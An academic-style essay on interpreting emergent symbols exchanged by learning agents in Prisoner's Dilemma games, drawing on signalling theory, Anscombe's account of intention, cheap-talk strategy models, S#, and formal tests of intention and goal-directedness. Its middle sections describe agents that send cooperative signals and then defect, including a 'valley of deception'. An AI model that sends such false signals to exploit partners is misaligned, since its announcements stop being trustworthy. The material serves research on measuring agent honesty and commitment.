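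If that response earned 5 in state 2 instead of 4, the baseline would stay at 4 and the content would become "state 1 or state 2", which is always true. A defender of the theory could reply that the full list changes more smoothly than the sentence that summarises it. It goes from ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ to ⟨0.75, 0.25, 0⟩, which correctly shows that state 2 now helps slightly to keep the signal in use.

Requiring an equilibrium causes a different problem for neural agents, which researchers often study before training has settled. In the secret-handshake cycle, cooperators use a symbol to find each other until mimics take over. Because this use is not stable, the symbol has no functional content on a strict reading, even while it helps the cooperators. A theorist could instead define content by what has kept the symbol in use so far. The first mimics would then be sending something false, and the symbol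 would lose its content once receivers stopped responding to it. Shea and colleagues accept that functional content can be defined in other ways than theirs.

### Reporting a state or directing an act

The theories so far leave open whether symbol 7 is a report or an instruction. Godfrey-Smith sees no point in telling a receiver how likely its own acts are, so he thinks a simple signal's content about those acts is closer to a command. According to Millikan, simple signals have "pushmi-pullyu" content, which both describes the world and directs the receiver.

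Lewis distinguishes a "signal-that", which reports a state, from a "signal-to", which directs an act, by asking which player has to deliberate. If the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver works out what to do, the signal is a report. If the sender works out what the receiver should do and the receiver does it, the signal is an instruction. When both descriptions fit, Lewis calls the signal neutral. His simplest game has no role for deliberation, so signal A is neutral between "the state is 1" and "do act 1".

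*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) adds deliberation to the game. One of its examples is the California ground squirrel, which has different alarm calls for aerial predators, such as hawks, and ground predators. The squirrels sometimes give the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for an aerial predator that is still far away, so the calls may have more to do with urgency than with the kind of predator. A call works like an order to hide when there is no time to think, and like a report when each squirrel has time to decide what to do.

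In Huttegger's game, the sender has to deliberate in state 1 and the receiver in state 2. The players earn 1 if the right player deliberates and the act fits the state, and 0 otherwise. In simulated evolution, every population learned to play perfectly, with one signal that directs and one that reports. When Huttegger allowed some mistakes about who deliberates to earn half the payoff, about 80% of populations still learned to play perfectly.

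*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes two objections to this model. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argues that an instruction should identify the act but not the state, and a report should do the reverse. In Huttegger's perfect patterns, each signal identifies both. Michael Franke objects that linguists do not tell statements from commands by finding out who deliberated. Chen points out that Franke's objection has less force for animal signals, which Huttegger also wanted to explain. It probably also has less force for neural agents.

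Zollman's own game has two receivers who must do different things. In state 1, receiver 1 should do act 1 and receiver 2 should do act 2. In state 2, they should swap. The sender can send each of them a different signal. Chen describes two kinds of solution:

| | Signals in state 1 (to receiver 1, receiver 2) | Signals in state 2 | What signal A identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports** | A, A | B, B | state 1 |
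| **Instructions** | A, B | B, A | act 1 |

When the signals are reports, the receivers respond to A with different acts, so A does not identify an act. When the signals are instructions, each receiver responds to A with act 1, but A alone does not identify the state because the sender uses A in both states.

Chen wanted one code to include both reports and instructions, with part of the message marking the difference, as grammar does in "the door is closed" and "close the door". In his game, one part of a message can identify a fact. The other can mark whether that fact is enough to determine what the receiver should do, or whether the receiver also has to check something only it can see. When simulated agents learned to play perfectly, they used the two parts this way about a third of the time. Chen admits that the marker could be interpreted as a report of another fact.

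A researcher could adapt Zollman's idea to symbol 7 by pairing the sender with two receivers, one that does best by copying the sender's move and one that does best by doing the opposite. If the sender sends symbol 7 to both whenever it is about to cooperate, and the first receiver cooperates while the second defects, the symbol works as a report. If the sender uses the symbol to get a particular receiver to cooperate, regardless of its own next move, and both receivers cooperate when they receive it, the symbol works as an instruction.

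If a sender in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma uses symbol 7 regardless of what it plans to do, then by this test the symbol is closer in meaning to "please cooperate" than to "I will cooperate".

### Forecasting an action or committing to it

Lewis's sender observes a state that it cannot change, but a sender that signals before its own move decides whether the signal comes true. "I will cooperate" could therefore be a forecast or express an intention. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes the two by how the speaker could justify the statement.

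The same words can express a prediction or an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* uses the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who has not studied might mean this as a prediction and justify it with evidence. A student who intends to fail would justify it with a reason for wanting to fail. Neural agents that exchange arbitrary symbols cannot give such justifications, but Anscombe has another example that is easier to turn into an experiment.

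A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are identical. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), if a list does not match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". A forecast should fit what happens, so it is mistaken if it doesn't, but when a person's action does not match their intention, the mistake may be in the action.

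Anscombe also notes that an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker does not carry the intention out. Similarly, a sender that defects after symbol 7 may have been going to defect all along or may have changed course, and the record of symbols and moves is the same in both cases.

For neural agents, a researcher can ask what further training changes after symbol 7 and the sender's move have come apart:

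| What training changes | New behaviour | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The signalling | The sender stops sending 7 before it defects | The detective's list |
| The acting | The sender stops defecting after it sends 7 | The shopping list |
| Neither | The mismatches continue | Neither list |

However, a mismatch between symbol and action does not always lower the reward that drives training. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a sender that sends symbol 7 and then defects against a cooperator earns 5. REINFORCE makes both the symbol and the defection more likely, so the mismatch becomes more common. In a repeated game, a tit-for-tat partner would punish the defection whatever symbol came first, so the sender might learn to cooperate for reasons unrelated to its symbols.

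A better test uses a partner that retaliates only when the sender defects after symbol 7, not after symbol 3. If the sender avoids retaliation mostly by sending 3 before it defects, it is treating symbol 7 more like a forecast. If it does so mostly by cooperating after it sends 7, it is treating the symbol more like a commitment.

The learning rule can still bias the result, because REINFORCE adjusts the probability of a rare choice more than the probability of a common one. Suppose a sender chooses symbol 7 with probability 90% and then cooperates with probability 90%, and its network has separate scores for symbols and moves. It sends 7, defects, and receives a reward of −1. With a learning rate of 1, its probability of sending 7 falls only from 90% to 88%, while its probability of cooperating rises from 90% to 98%. The move changed more only because defection was the rarer choice, even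 though the sender appears to be correcting its action to fit its symbol. Starting with symbols and moves that are equally common would remove this bias.

The training test cannot prove that a symbol is a commitment, because direction of fit depends on where the mistake lies, not on what gets changed afterwards. A shopper who forgets the bread and then crosses it off his list has still made a mistake in his shopping. But nobody has given these agents a standard for what counts as a mistake, so how they correct mismatches may be the best available evidence.

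A researcher can also test whether the symbol guides the sender's own move. A shopping list is a message to oneself, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that memory in general can work in a similar way. If the sender's network receives its own earlier symbol as an input, the researcher can replace 3 with 7 just before the sender moves. If the sender then cooperates more often, with everything else the same, the symbol helps determine its move. If the network does not receive the symbol and keeps no record of it, the symbol cannot guide the move, even if the two match because they depend on shared features.

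## Separate the label from the strategy

A symbol can commit its sender to cooperating in the next round without specifying what the sender would do if its partner behaved differently. Players with quite different strategies can send the same symbol, even in a very small game.

### Eight strategies and one signal

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with cheap talk. Before the round, each player either announces an intention to cooperate or stays silent. Each then learns what the other did and chooses a move.

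A strategy in this game has three parts: whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals, and what to do if the partner stays silent. Each part has two options, so there are eight strategies. A three-letter code lists the choices in order, starting with A for announcing or N for staying silent. All but one of the names below come from *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

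| Code | Signals? | If partner signals | If partner is silent | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | yes | cooperate | cooperate | unconditional cooperation |
| ACD | yes | cooperate | defect | conditional cooperation |
| ADC | yes | defect | cooperate | paradoxical cooperation |
| ADD | yes | defect | defect | strategic defection |
| NCC | no | cooperate | cooperate | silent cooperation |
| NCD | no | cooperate | defect | conditional defection |
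| NDC | no | defect | cooperate | suspicious cooperation |
| NDD | no | defect | defect | unconditional defection |

Suppose all eight strategies are equally common. Identifying one of them takes three bits of information, and the signal provides one bit because it rules out four strategies. But that bit is only the first letter of the code, which records whether the player signals, and the other two letters, which give the player's responses, are as uncertain as before. Two of the four signalling strategies cooperate with a partner that signals, and so do two of the four silent strategies. The same is true if the partner stays silent, so the signal doesn't help predict what the player will do next.

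The signal is more useful if some strategies are more common than others. Suppose 40% of players use ACC, 20% use ACD, 10% use ADD and 30% use NDD, and they meet at random. Since 70% of partners signal, the ACD players cooperate 70% of the time. Signallers as a group cooperate in (40 + 0.7 × 20)/70, or about 77%, of their games, and silent players never do. The signal gives about 0.45 bits of information about a player's action, out of a possible 1.

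A researcher who labelled this signal "I will cooperate" would be right about three times out of four. But the signaller could have any of three strategies, with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This leaves about 1.4 bits of uncertainty about the strategy, not much less than the 1.6 bits if all three were equally likely.

That uncertainty matters to the partner. Signallers cooperate 77% of the time on average, but the rate is 86% when the partner also signals and 57% when it stays silent, because then only the ACC players cooperate.

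Silence identifies a strategy in this population because only the NDD players are silent. An earlier model by Song and colleagues allowed only these four strategies and left out the three silent ones that sometimes cooperate, so silence always went with defection.

A larger vocabulary does not solve the problem. With *k* symbols, a strategy specifies which symbol to send and a move for each symbol the partner might send, so there are *k* × 2ᵏ strategies. If they are all equally common, a symbol gives a third of the information needed to identify one when there are two or four symbols, and only a quarter when there are ten:

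| Symbols | Strategies | Bits needed to identify one | Bits a symbol gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

More symbols help if the agents use only a few strategies and send a different symbol with each. A researcher would have to show that the agents do this.

### What happens if the symbols are swapped

Suppose every player swaps signaling and silence, both in what it sends and in how it responds to its partner. Every pair of players makes the same moves as before.

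A conditional cooperator (ACD) used to signal, cooperate with partners that signalled and defect against silent ones. After the swap, it stays silent, cooperates with silent partners and defects against those that signal. Its code is now NDC, which Song and colleagues call suspicious cooperation. In both versions, the player cooperates with partners that made the same choice as it did. The eight strategies form four such pairs:

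| Rule | Version that signals | Version that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | unconditional cooperation (ACC) | silent cooperation (NCC) |
| Cooperate if the partner made the same choice | conditional cooperation (ACD) | suspicious cooperation (NDC) |
| Cooperate if the partner made the other choice | paradoxical cooperation (ADC) | conditional defection (NCD) |
| Always defect | strategic defection (ADD) | unconditional defection (NDD) |

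The two versions in the third row follow the same rule, but one has "cooperation" in its name and the other has "defection". The paper on exploration gives NDC another name, "specious cooperation". These names make sense only if the signal already means "I intend to cooperate". Under that reading, defecting against someone who signals looks suspicious or deceitful, and cooperating with someone who stays silent looks odd.

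The label also affects the payoffs. Song and colleagues deduct a "reasoning cost" from every strategy except ACC and NDD, which they regard as simple habits in which the signal matches the action. Yet a silent cooperator (NCC) incurs the cost and an unconditional cooperator (ACC) doesn't, though both ignore their partner's signal. The cost could be realistic, because people may well find it easier to say what they are going to do. But without it, the two versions of each rule would be exact mirror images.

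A researcher can run the same check on trained agents by swapping two symbols throughout the record of play. If the swap changes a strategy's name from "conditional cooperation" to "suspicious cooperation" but leaves every move the same, the difference in name comes from the label.

### Who sends the signal can change

Song and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to copy others with higher payoffs. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 1 + *r*, and the cooperator gets −*r*, so a larger *r* makes the dilemma harder.

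As in the earlier model, cheap talk did little for cooperation in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone. When payoffs strongly affected which strategies were copied and reasoning had no cost, the two strategies that always defect took over. With a reasoning cost of 0.2, only unconditional defection (NDD) took over.

Cooperation did much better on a lattice, a grid on which each of 40,000 players met only its four neighbours. It stayed common up to an *r* of about 0.3 as long as the reasoning cost was below about 0.25. With only the original four strategies, cooperation declined rapidly once *r* passed 0.15.

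The silent version of conditional cooperation helps to explain the difference. With *r* at 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, the population went through a cycle that resembles the secret handshake. The payoffs show why each group could replace the one before it:

1. **Unconditional defectors (NDD)** earn 0 with each other.
2. **Conditional cooperators (ACD)** earn 0.94 with each other and lose only the reasoning cost of 0.06 against defectors, so their clusters grow.
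3. **Unconditional cooperators (ACC)** earn 1 with each other and with conditional cooperators. They replace the conditional cooperators because they pay no reasoning cost.
4. **Suspicious cooperators (NDC)** defect against anyone who signals, so they earn 0.96 against unconditional cooperators, who get −0.02. They earn 0.94 with each other and spread.
5. **Unconditional defectors (NDD)** are silent too, so suspicious cooperators cooperate with them. The defectors earn 1.02 from this and return.

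As with the secret handshake, a label that fits one stage can be wrong at another. All agents are silent in a cluster of unconditional defectors and in a cluster of suspicious cooperators, but they cooperate only in the second.

Conditional and suspicious cooperators play different parts in this cycle even though they follow the same rule. Players who signal and always cooperate are common because they lose no payoff to reasoning, and suspicious cooperators exploit them. Conditional cooperators would exploit silent cooperators in the same way, but those are rare.

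When *r* was 0.2, false signals could suppress cooperation. At a reasoning cost of 0.1, conditional cooperators spread among unconditional defectors. Strategic defectors (ADD) then sent the same signal as the conditional cooperators, earned 1.1 from each one they met, and replaced them. Because unconditional defectors avoided the reasoning cost, they then replaced the strategic defectors. Cooperation survived only in clusters of conditional cooperators.

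Song and colleagues call this region the "valley of deception" and place it at reasoning costs between about 0.08 and 0.2. They also report that cooperation dominates at 0.18, so the valley seems to end slightly below 0.2. By that point, the reasoning cost is too high for false signalling to survive. Cooperation collapses once the cost exceeds about 0.25, because conditional cooperators disappear as well.

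In the paper on exploration, Song and colleagues varied how often players tried a strategy at random instead of copying a neighbour. They averaged over many values of *r* and the reasoning cost, both between 0 and 0.3. Cooperation was highest when players chose at random about once in every 1,000 updates, on the lattice and on two other networks in which players had about four neighbours each.

They attribute this peak to the length of the cycle. If players rarely explore, a population of defectors can persist for a long time before conditional cooperators appear. If players explore too often, new strategies appear everywhere at once and break up the clusters that protect cooperators. Exploration made little difference in well-mixed populations, and it reduced cooperation in networks where a few players had very many neighbours. It also could not sustain cooperation when the dilemma was strong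 or reasoning carried a large penalty.

Neural agents do not copy their neighbours, so they may not go through the same cycles. But the eight strategies and the overlap between their signals do not depend on how the players learn.

### Settled play hides differences

Even a perfect record of symbols and moves may not reveal a strategy. As in the four-round example, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat differ only after a partner defects. If training has settled on mutual cooperation, the record contains no rounds that could distinguish them.

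More of the same data does not help distinguish the two strategies. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking they are equally likely. Both predict cooperation with certainty after every round in which the partner cooperated, so the odds are still even after a million such rounds.

Each defection by the partner would show whether the player retaliates. If the partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance of at least one defection is 63% in 100 rounds and almost 100% in 1,000. But trained agents often make nearly the same choice every time, so researchers have few accidents to learn from.

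The training reward doesn't distinguish the two strategies either, because both earn 3 per round against a cooperator. Further training can also change a response that no longer comes up, because the same weights produce all of the agent's responses. An agent that retaliated early in training might no longer do so by the end, even if its symbols and ordinary play look the same. To claim that symbol 7 means "I play tit-for-tat", a researcher therefore has to test the agent as it is now.

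This problem also arises in the game with eight strategies. Unconditional and conditional cooperators always signal to each other and cooperate. They respond differently only when a partner stays silent.

### A test for symbols with the same label

Testing whether symbols distinguish complete strategies requires several agents with different strategies. A single agent with fixed weights has only one complete strategy, which includes its rule for choosing symbols. If it sends symbol 7 in some rounds and symbol 9 in others, the symbols can at most distinguish different plans for the rest of the game.

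For two symbols from the same agent, the test could go like this:

1. Save the game just before the sender chooses its symbol, and have it send symbol 7.
2. Keep symbol 7 fixed and vary what the partner says and does. Include partners that defect once, defect repeatedly, or return to cooperating after a defection.
3. Record the sender's probability of cooperating each time it moves.
4. Return to the saved point, have the sender send symbol 9, and repeat the same tests.
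5. Compare the results. If the sender responds in the same way after both symbols, treat them as synonyms. If it doesn't, the differences show what the symbols say about its plan.

Replacing the symbol is no use if the sender's network neither receives nor remembers it. The symbols could still correspond to different plans, because the sender chooses them after different observations. To test this, the researcher should collect situations that led to each symbol and continue all of them with the same set of partners. If the sender's behavior then differs between symbols, the symbol marks a plan, although this does not show that the symbol helps to carry it out.

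Suppose a researcher has labelled three symbols "cooperate" and gets these invented results:

| Partner's symbol | Partner's last move | Cooperates after sending 7 | Cooperates after sending 9 | Cooperates after sending 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | cooperated | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 7 | defected | 95% | 8% | 95% |
| 3 | cooperated | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| 3 | defected | 94% | 6% | 95% |

The sender behaves much like always-cooperate after symbols 7 and 4, so these two appear to be synonyms in this test. After symbol 9, it behaves much like tit-for-tat. If settled play contained only the situation in the first row, all three symbols would look the same.

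The researcher can test every situation the sender could face if it remembers only the last round and sees one of two symbols from its partner. The last round had four possible outcomes, so there are eight situations after the first round, plus two in the first round, when there is no earlier outcome. An agent with a longer memory faces far too many situations to test, so the researcher can say only that the tests found no difference. Some of the tests may also involve histories that never occurred in training, and the network's responses to those could be arbitrary.

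Two symbols that are treated as synonyms may still differ in other ways. For example, one might tell the partner something about the payoffs, even if the sender follows the same plan after both. If the partner responds differently to them, the sender's actual play will differ too, so the researcher has to control what the partner does.

The same test could show whether [10, 15] and [20, 33] encode the different strategies that Liu suggests in *AI Mother Tongue*. In the original experiment, each sequence is a move, so the sender makes no later move that could be measured. In a new version, agent A could send a sequence, B could move, and A could then choose its own move separately. The agents would also need a reason to vary their behavior, which the joint reward did not give them.

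In this new game, the suggested strategies would predict different results:

| Strategy behind A's sequence | A's move if B cooperates | A's move if B defects | What B should expect from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cooperation | cooperate | cooperate | cooperation |
| Wait and see | cooperate | defect | the same move as its own |
| Feigned defection | cooperate | cooperate | defection |

Testing A's responses could identify waiting and seeing but could not distinguish feigned defection from simple cooperation. For that, the researcher would also have to check whether B treats the sequence like those that usually come before a defection. If neither A nor B ever responds differently to [10, 15] than to [20, 33], there is no reason to assign the two sequences different strategies.

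### When the message comes from the strategy

Designers can also link messages to strategies themselves. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes S# ("S sharp"), an algorithm that generates its messages from the strategy it is currently following.

S# first uses the game's payoffs to compute a set of strategies, which Crandall and colleagues call experts. It then repeats these steps:

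1. It finds the experts that could earn at least as much as it currently aims for.
2. If its partner has proposed a plan, it looks among these for experts that fit the plan.
3. It chooses one expert and follows it for several rounds.
4. It adjusts its aim according to what it earned.

Two kinds of expert can look the same once play has settled. An "expectant follower", such as always-cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, carries out its part of a joint plan whatever its partner does. A "trigger strategy", such as a generous form of tit-for-tat, also offers a plan but punishes a partner that departs from it. The two kinds differ only in the punishment, so they look the same as long as the partner keeps to the plan.

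The punishment lasts until the partner has earned less than it would have by keeping to the plan. Suppose the plan is mutual cooperation, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and the partner starts to defect. It gets 5 in the first round and at most 1 in each round of punishment. After two rounds of punishment it has at most 7, but it would have had 9 if it had cooperated in all three rounds.

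S#'s messages can distinguish the two kinds of expert before anyone defects. Each expert has its own rules for turning events in the game into messages. A trigger strategy's first messages are a proposal and a threat to punish the partner for not following it. Its later messages may praise the partner, complain, announce a punishment or offer forgiveness. An expectant follower has no punishment to threaten. The messages are English phrases from a fixed list, which has 19 entries in *Cooperating with Machines*, a 2017 preprint by Crandall, Oudah and colleagues.

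In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other repeated games with each other and with S#. They did not know whether their partner was a person or a program. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S#'s intentions about as clear as other people's.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of these pairings. Crandall and colleagues attribute this partly to people breaking their promises and abandoning cooperation after it had begun. S# usually did what it had proposed, because its proposals came from the plan it was going to follow. Honest messages are only part of the explanation, though, since even without messages, two copies of S# cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could talk.

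A message from S# still doesn't identify its complete strategy. It reflects the expert that S# is following now, but S# may switch to another after a few rounds, and the rules for switching are part of the strategy. The evidence that S#'s messages reflect the expert it is following is in its code. A partner can't verify this from the messages alone, because another program could make the same threats and never carry them out.

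In open-source game theory, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and then chooses a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes several programs that cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

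The simplest, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984. Two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 each. If either player submitted any other program, CliqueBot would defect and that player would earn at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot identifies its partner's strategy only by recognising its own code, so it would defect against a program that behaves exactly as it does but has one variable with a different name.

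*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this weakness with programs that prove facts about each other, so their code does not have to match. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of DupocBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Since the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's.

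A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating, and all the others copy it. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Like the test for symbols with the same label, this method depends on what the other player does rather than on how it is labeled.

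Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program receives only probabilities for which program its opponent might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. A signal provides similar information. In the population of four strategies, the partner can infer from it that the sender is an unconditional cooperator with probability 4/7, a conditional cooperator with probability 2/7 or a strategic defector with probability 1/7. Cheap talk is less dependable than reading code because a defector can send the cooperators' signal without changing how it plays.

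## Ask whether the sender has an intention to express

Anscombe's shopper can write down what he intends to buy because he already intends to buy it. A neural agent that sends symbol 7 may have no intention for the symbol to express. Philosophers disagree about what an agent needs in order to have an intention, and a small network qualifies on some accounts but not others.

### Bratman and Dennett

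In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions are a separate kind of mental state, which beliefs and desires can't replace. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use conflicting desires to explain the difference. Someone may want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at work. Once she intends to go to the beach, she has settled the question and stops weighing the two.

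Her intention then affects what she thinks about. According to *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013), a prior intention creates problems to solve, such as how to get to the beach, and rules out conflicting options, such as a Saturday meeting. It also persists, so she doesn't have to decide again every hour, and other people can plan around her. She should still reconsider if the forecast changes to a storm.

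*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a similar idea to define intentions in AI systems. Each consists of a target, a priority, a condition for keeping it in force, a condition for ending it, and a set of permitted ways to act on it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account requires much less inside the agent. An agent has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. For example, a chess program's next move is usually easier to predict by asking what the program is trying to achieve than by tracing its code.

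On Bratman's account, a network without memory that receives the payoffs and produces a symbol and a move in one pass has no intention to express. No state lasts from one decision to the next, and the network does no further planning that such a state could constrain. Even if it moves one step after sending the symbol, it works out the move afresh from whatever it observes then.

On Dennett's account, the same network could have an intention, but attributing one to it may not be very useful. If the network cooperates whenever the first payoff is above 3, that rule already predicts everything it does. Attributing an intention helps more with an agent that reaches the same outcome in different ways as its circumstances change, because the list of rules needed to predict its behavior would be very long.

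### Would the sender still send the symbol?

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that can be applied to trained agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, similarly ask whether another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

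Suppose a sender always defects in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Its partner cooperates after symbol 7 and defects after symbol 3, so the sender earns 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Symbol 7 also turns on a lamp, which doesn't affect the payoffs. The table shows what happens if the experimenter guarantees one of these outcomes whichever symbol the sender sends.

| Guaranteed outcome | Payoff from sending 7 | Payoff from sending 3 | Did the sender intend it? |
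|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | |
| The lamp is on | 5 | 1 | No |
| The partner cooperates | 5 | 5 | Yes |

The sender uses symbol 7 to make its partner cooperate, and turning on the lamp is a side effect. The sender does not intend to cooperate itself, so a researcher who translated symbol 7 as "I intend to cooperate" would be wrong. The definition identifies the purpose of sending a symbol, which may differ from the intention the symbol supposedly expresses.

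In the formal version, π is the agent's policy, π′ is an alternative and *Y* is a set of outcomes. The main condition is:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π

*Y* must also be as small as possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show why the definition needs a set. Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If either were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 by killing the other, so testing the deaths separately would suggest that he intended neither. He loses his reason to plant the bomb only if both were going to die anyway, so he intended both deaths.

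Ward and colleagues add that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence. In their example, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it.

The result also depends on which alternatives the researcher considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, if the sender's partner cooperates whether the sender sends symbol 7 or stays silent, then compared with staying silent, the sender gains nothing by sending the symbol and so intends nothing by it.

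Applying these definitions requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, which researchers usually can't read off a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test in which experimenters guarantee the outcome in advance and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents playing the video game CoinRun. One agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went on to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route, which they count as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

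To test symbol 7, a researcher could guarantee the partner's cooperation and see whether the sender still sends the symbol. The sender's input would have to include the guarantee. Stopping would also have to earn more than continuing, which it doesn't in the table, where both symbols earn 5 once cooperation is guaranteed. Deducting 0.1 from the sender's reward each time it sent symbol 7 would make the symbol worth sending only while the partner still needed persuading. If the sender stopped only after more training, that would be weaker evidence of an intention, because the training procedure would have produced the change.

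Even a positive result may not show much. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that almost any system that adapts could count as having intentions under their behavioural definition. A thermostat that turns off the heating in an already warm room would seem to qualify. The behavioural definition matches their full definition only if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches to an equally good alternative when it has no reason to keep its original behaviour.

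These definitions also leave out most of what Bratman meant by commitment. Ward and colleagues argue that they cover commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy, including its future decisions. But every fixed policy determines future decisions, whether or not the agent has settled anything. Ward and colleagues mainly aim to define the intention *with which* an agent acts. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists this as one of Anscombe's three forms of intention, alongside intentional action and intention for the future. "I will cooperate" would express an intention for the future.

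### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure of how goal-directed an agent is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) explain it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse in a maze. The mouse is directed towards the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "the mouse is trying to reach the cheese" predicts its turns. Random turns give the lowest score, and always taking the best turn, when there is only one, gives the highest.

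A low score could also mean that the mouse wants the cheese but can't find it. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to separate these two explanations by estimating what an agent can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure is objective. Several goals can predict the same behaviour, and a second agent makes the problem worse. If one of two mice competing for the cheese moves away from it, the mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Likewise, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, an agent that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner could be maximising its own payoff, its partner's or their total. A high score for one of these goals would not rule out the other two.

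Looking inside the agent can help show whether it has an intention. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square on a grid, one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the model had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

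Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal values. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. After the model had reasoned in text, its internal values contained less information about the longer plan and more about the next move. These probe results are better evidence of planning than behaviour alone, although a probe can find information that the model does not use.

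An agent can pursue a goal and still make a new decision at every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which comes closer to measuring commitment because it examines whether an agent keeps its goal despite attempts to redirect it. At the lowest level, behaviour is "purely reactive". At the next level, the agent can restate a goal but is easily redirected. The small network without memory would presumably be at the lowest level.

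### Change the payoffs after the message

A researcher could test for commitment by changing the payoffs after the sender has sent its symbol but before it moves. If the sender has settled on cooperating, it should still cooperate after a small change but reconsider after a large one. The example below uses invented results.

Suppose the sender plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, with an 80% chance of another round. The partner ignores symbols, so acting against its own announcement does not in itself lower the sender's payoff. By defecting once, the sender gains 2 now but loses an expected 2.4 in the next round, so cooperating is better by 0.4. The researcher offers a one-time bonus for defecting in this round. An agent that only maximises its payoff will defect if the bonus is above 0.4, no matter when it learns of the bonus.

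| Bonus for defecting | Payoff maximiser | Committed sender, bonus known before it signals | Committed sender, bonus appears after it sends 7 | Sender that ignores the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 10 | defects | defects | defects | cooperates |

The middle row has the important comparison. The committed sender faces the same payoffs in both columns, but it cooperates only if it had already settled on cooperating when the bonus appeared. The bottom row distinguishes commitment from failing to notice the change. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) similarly defines a "utilitarian intention" as one the agent stays committed to only as long as its utility does not fall below a set level.

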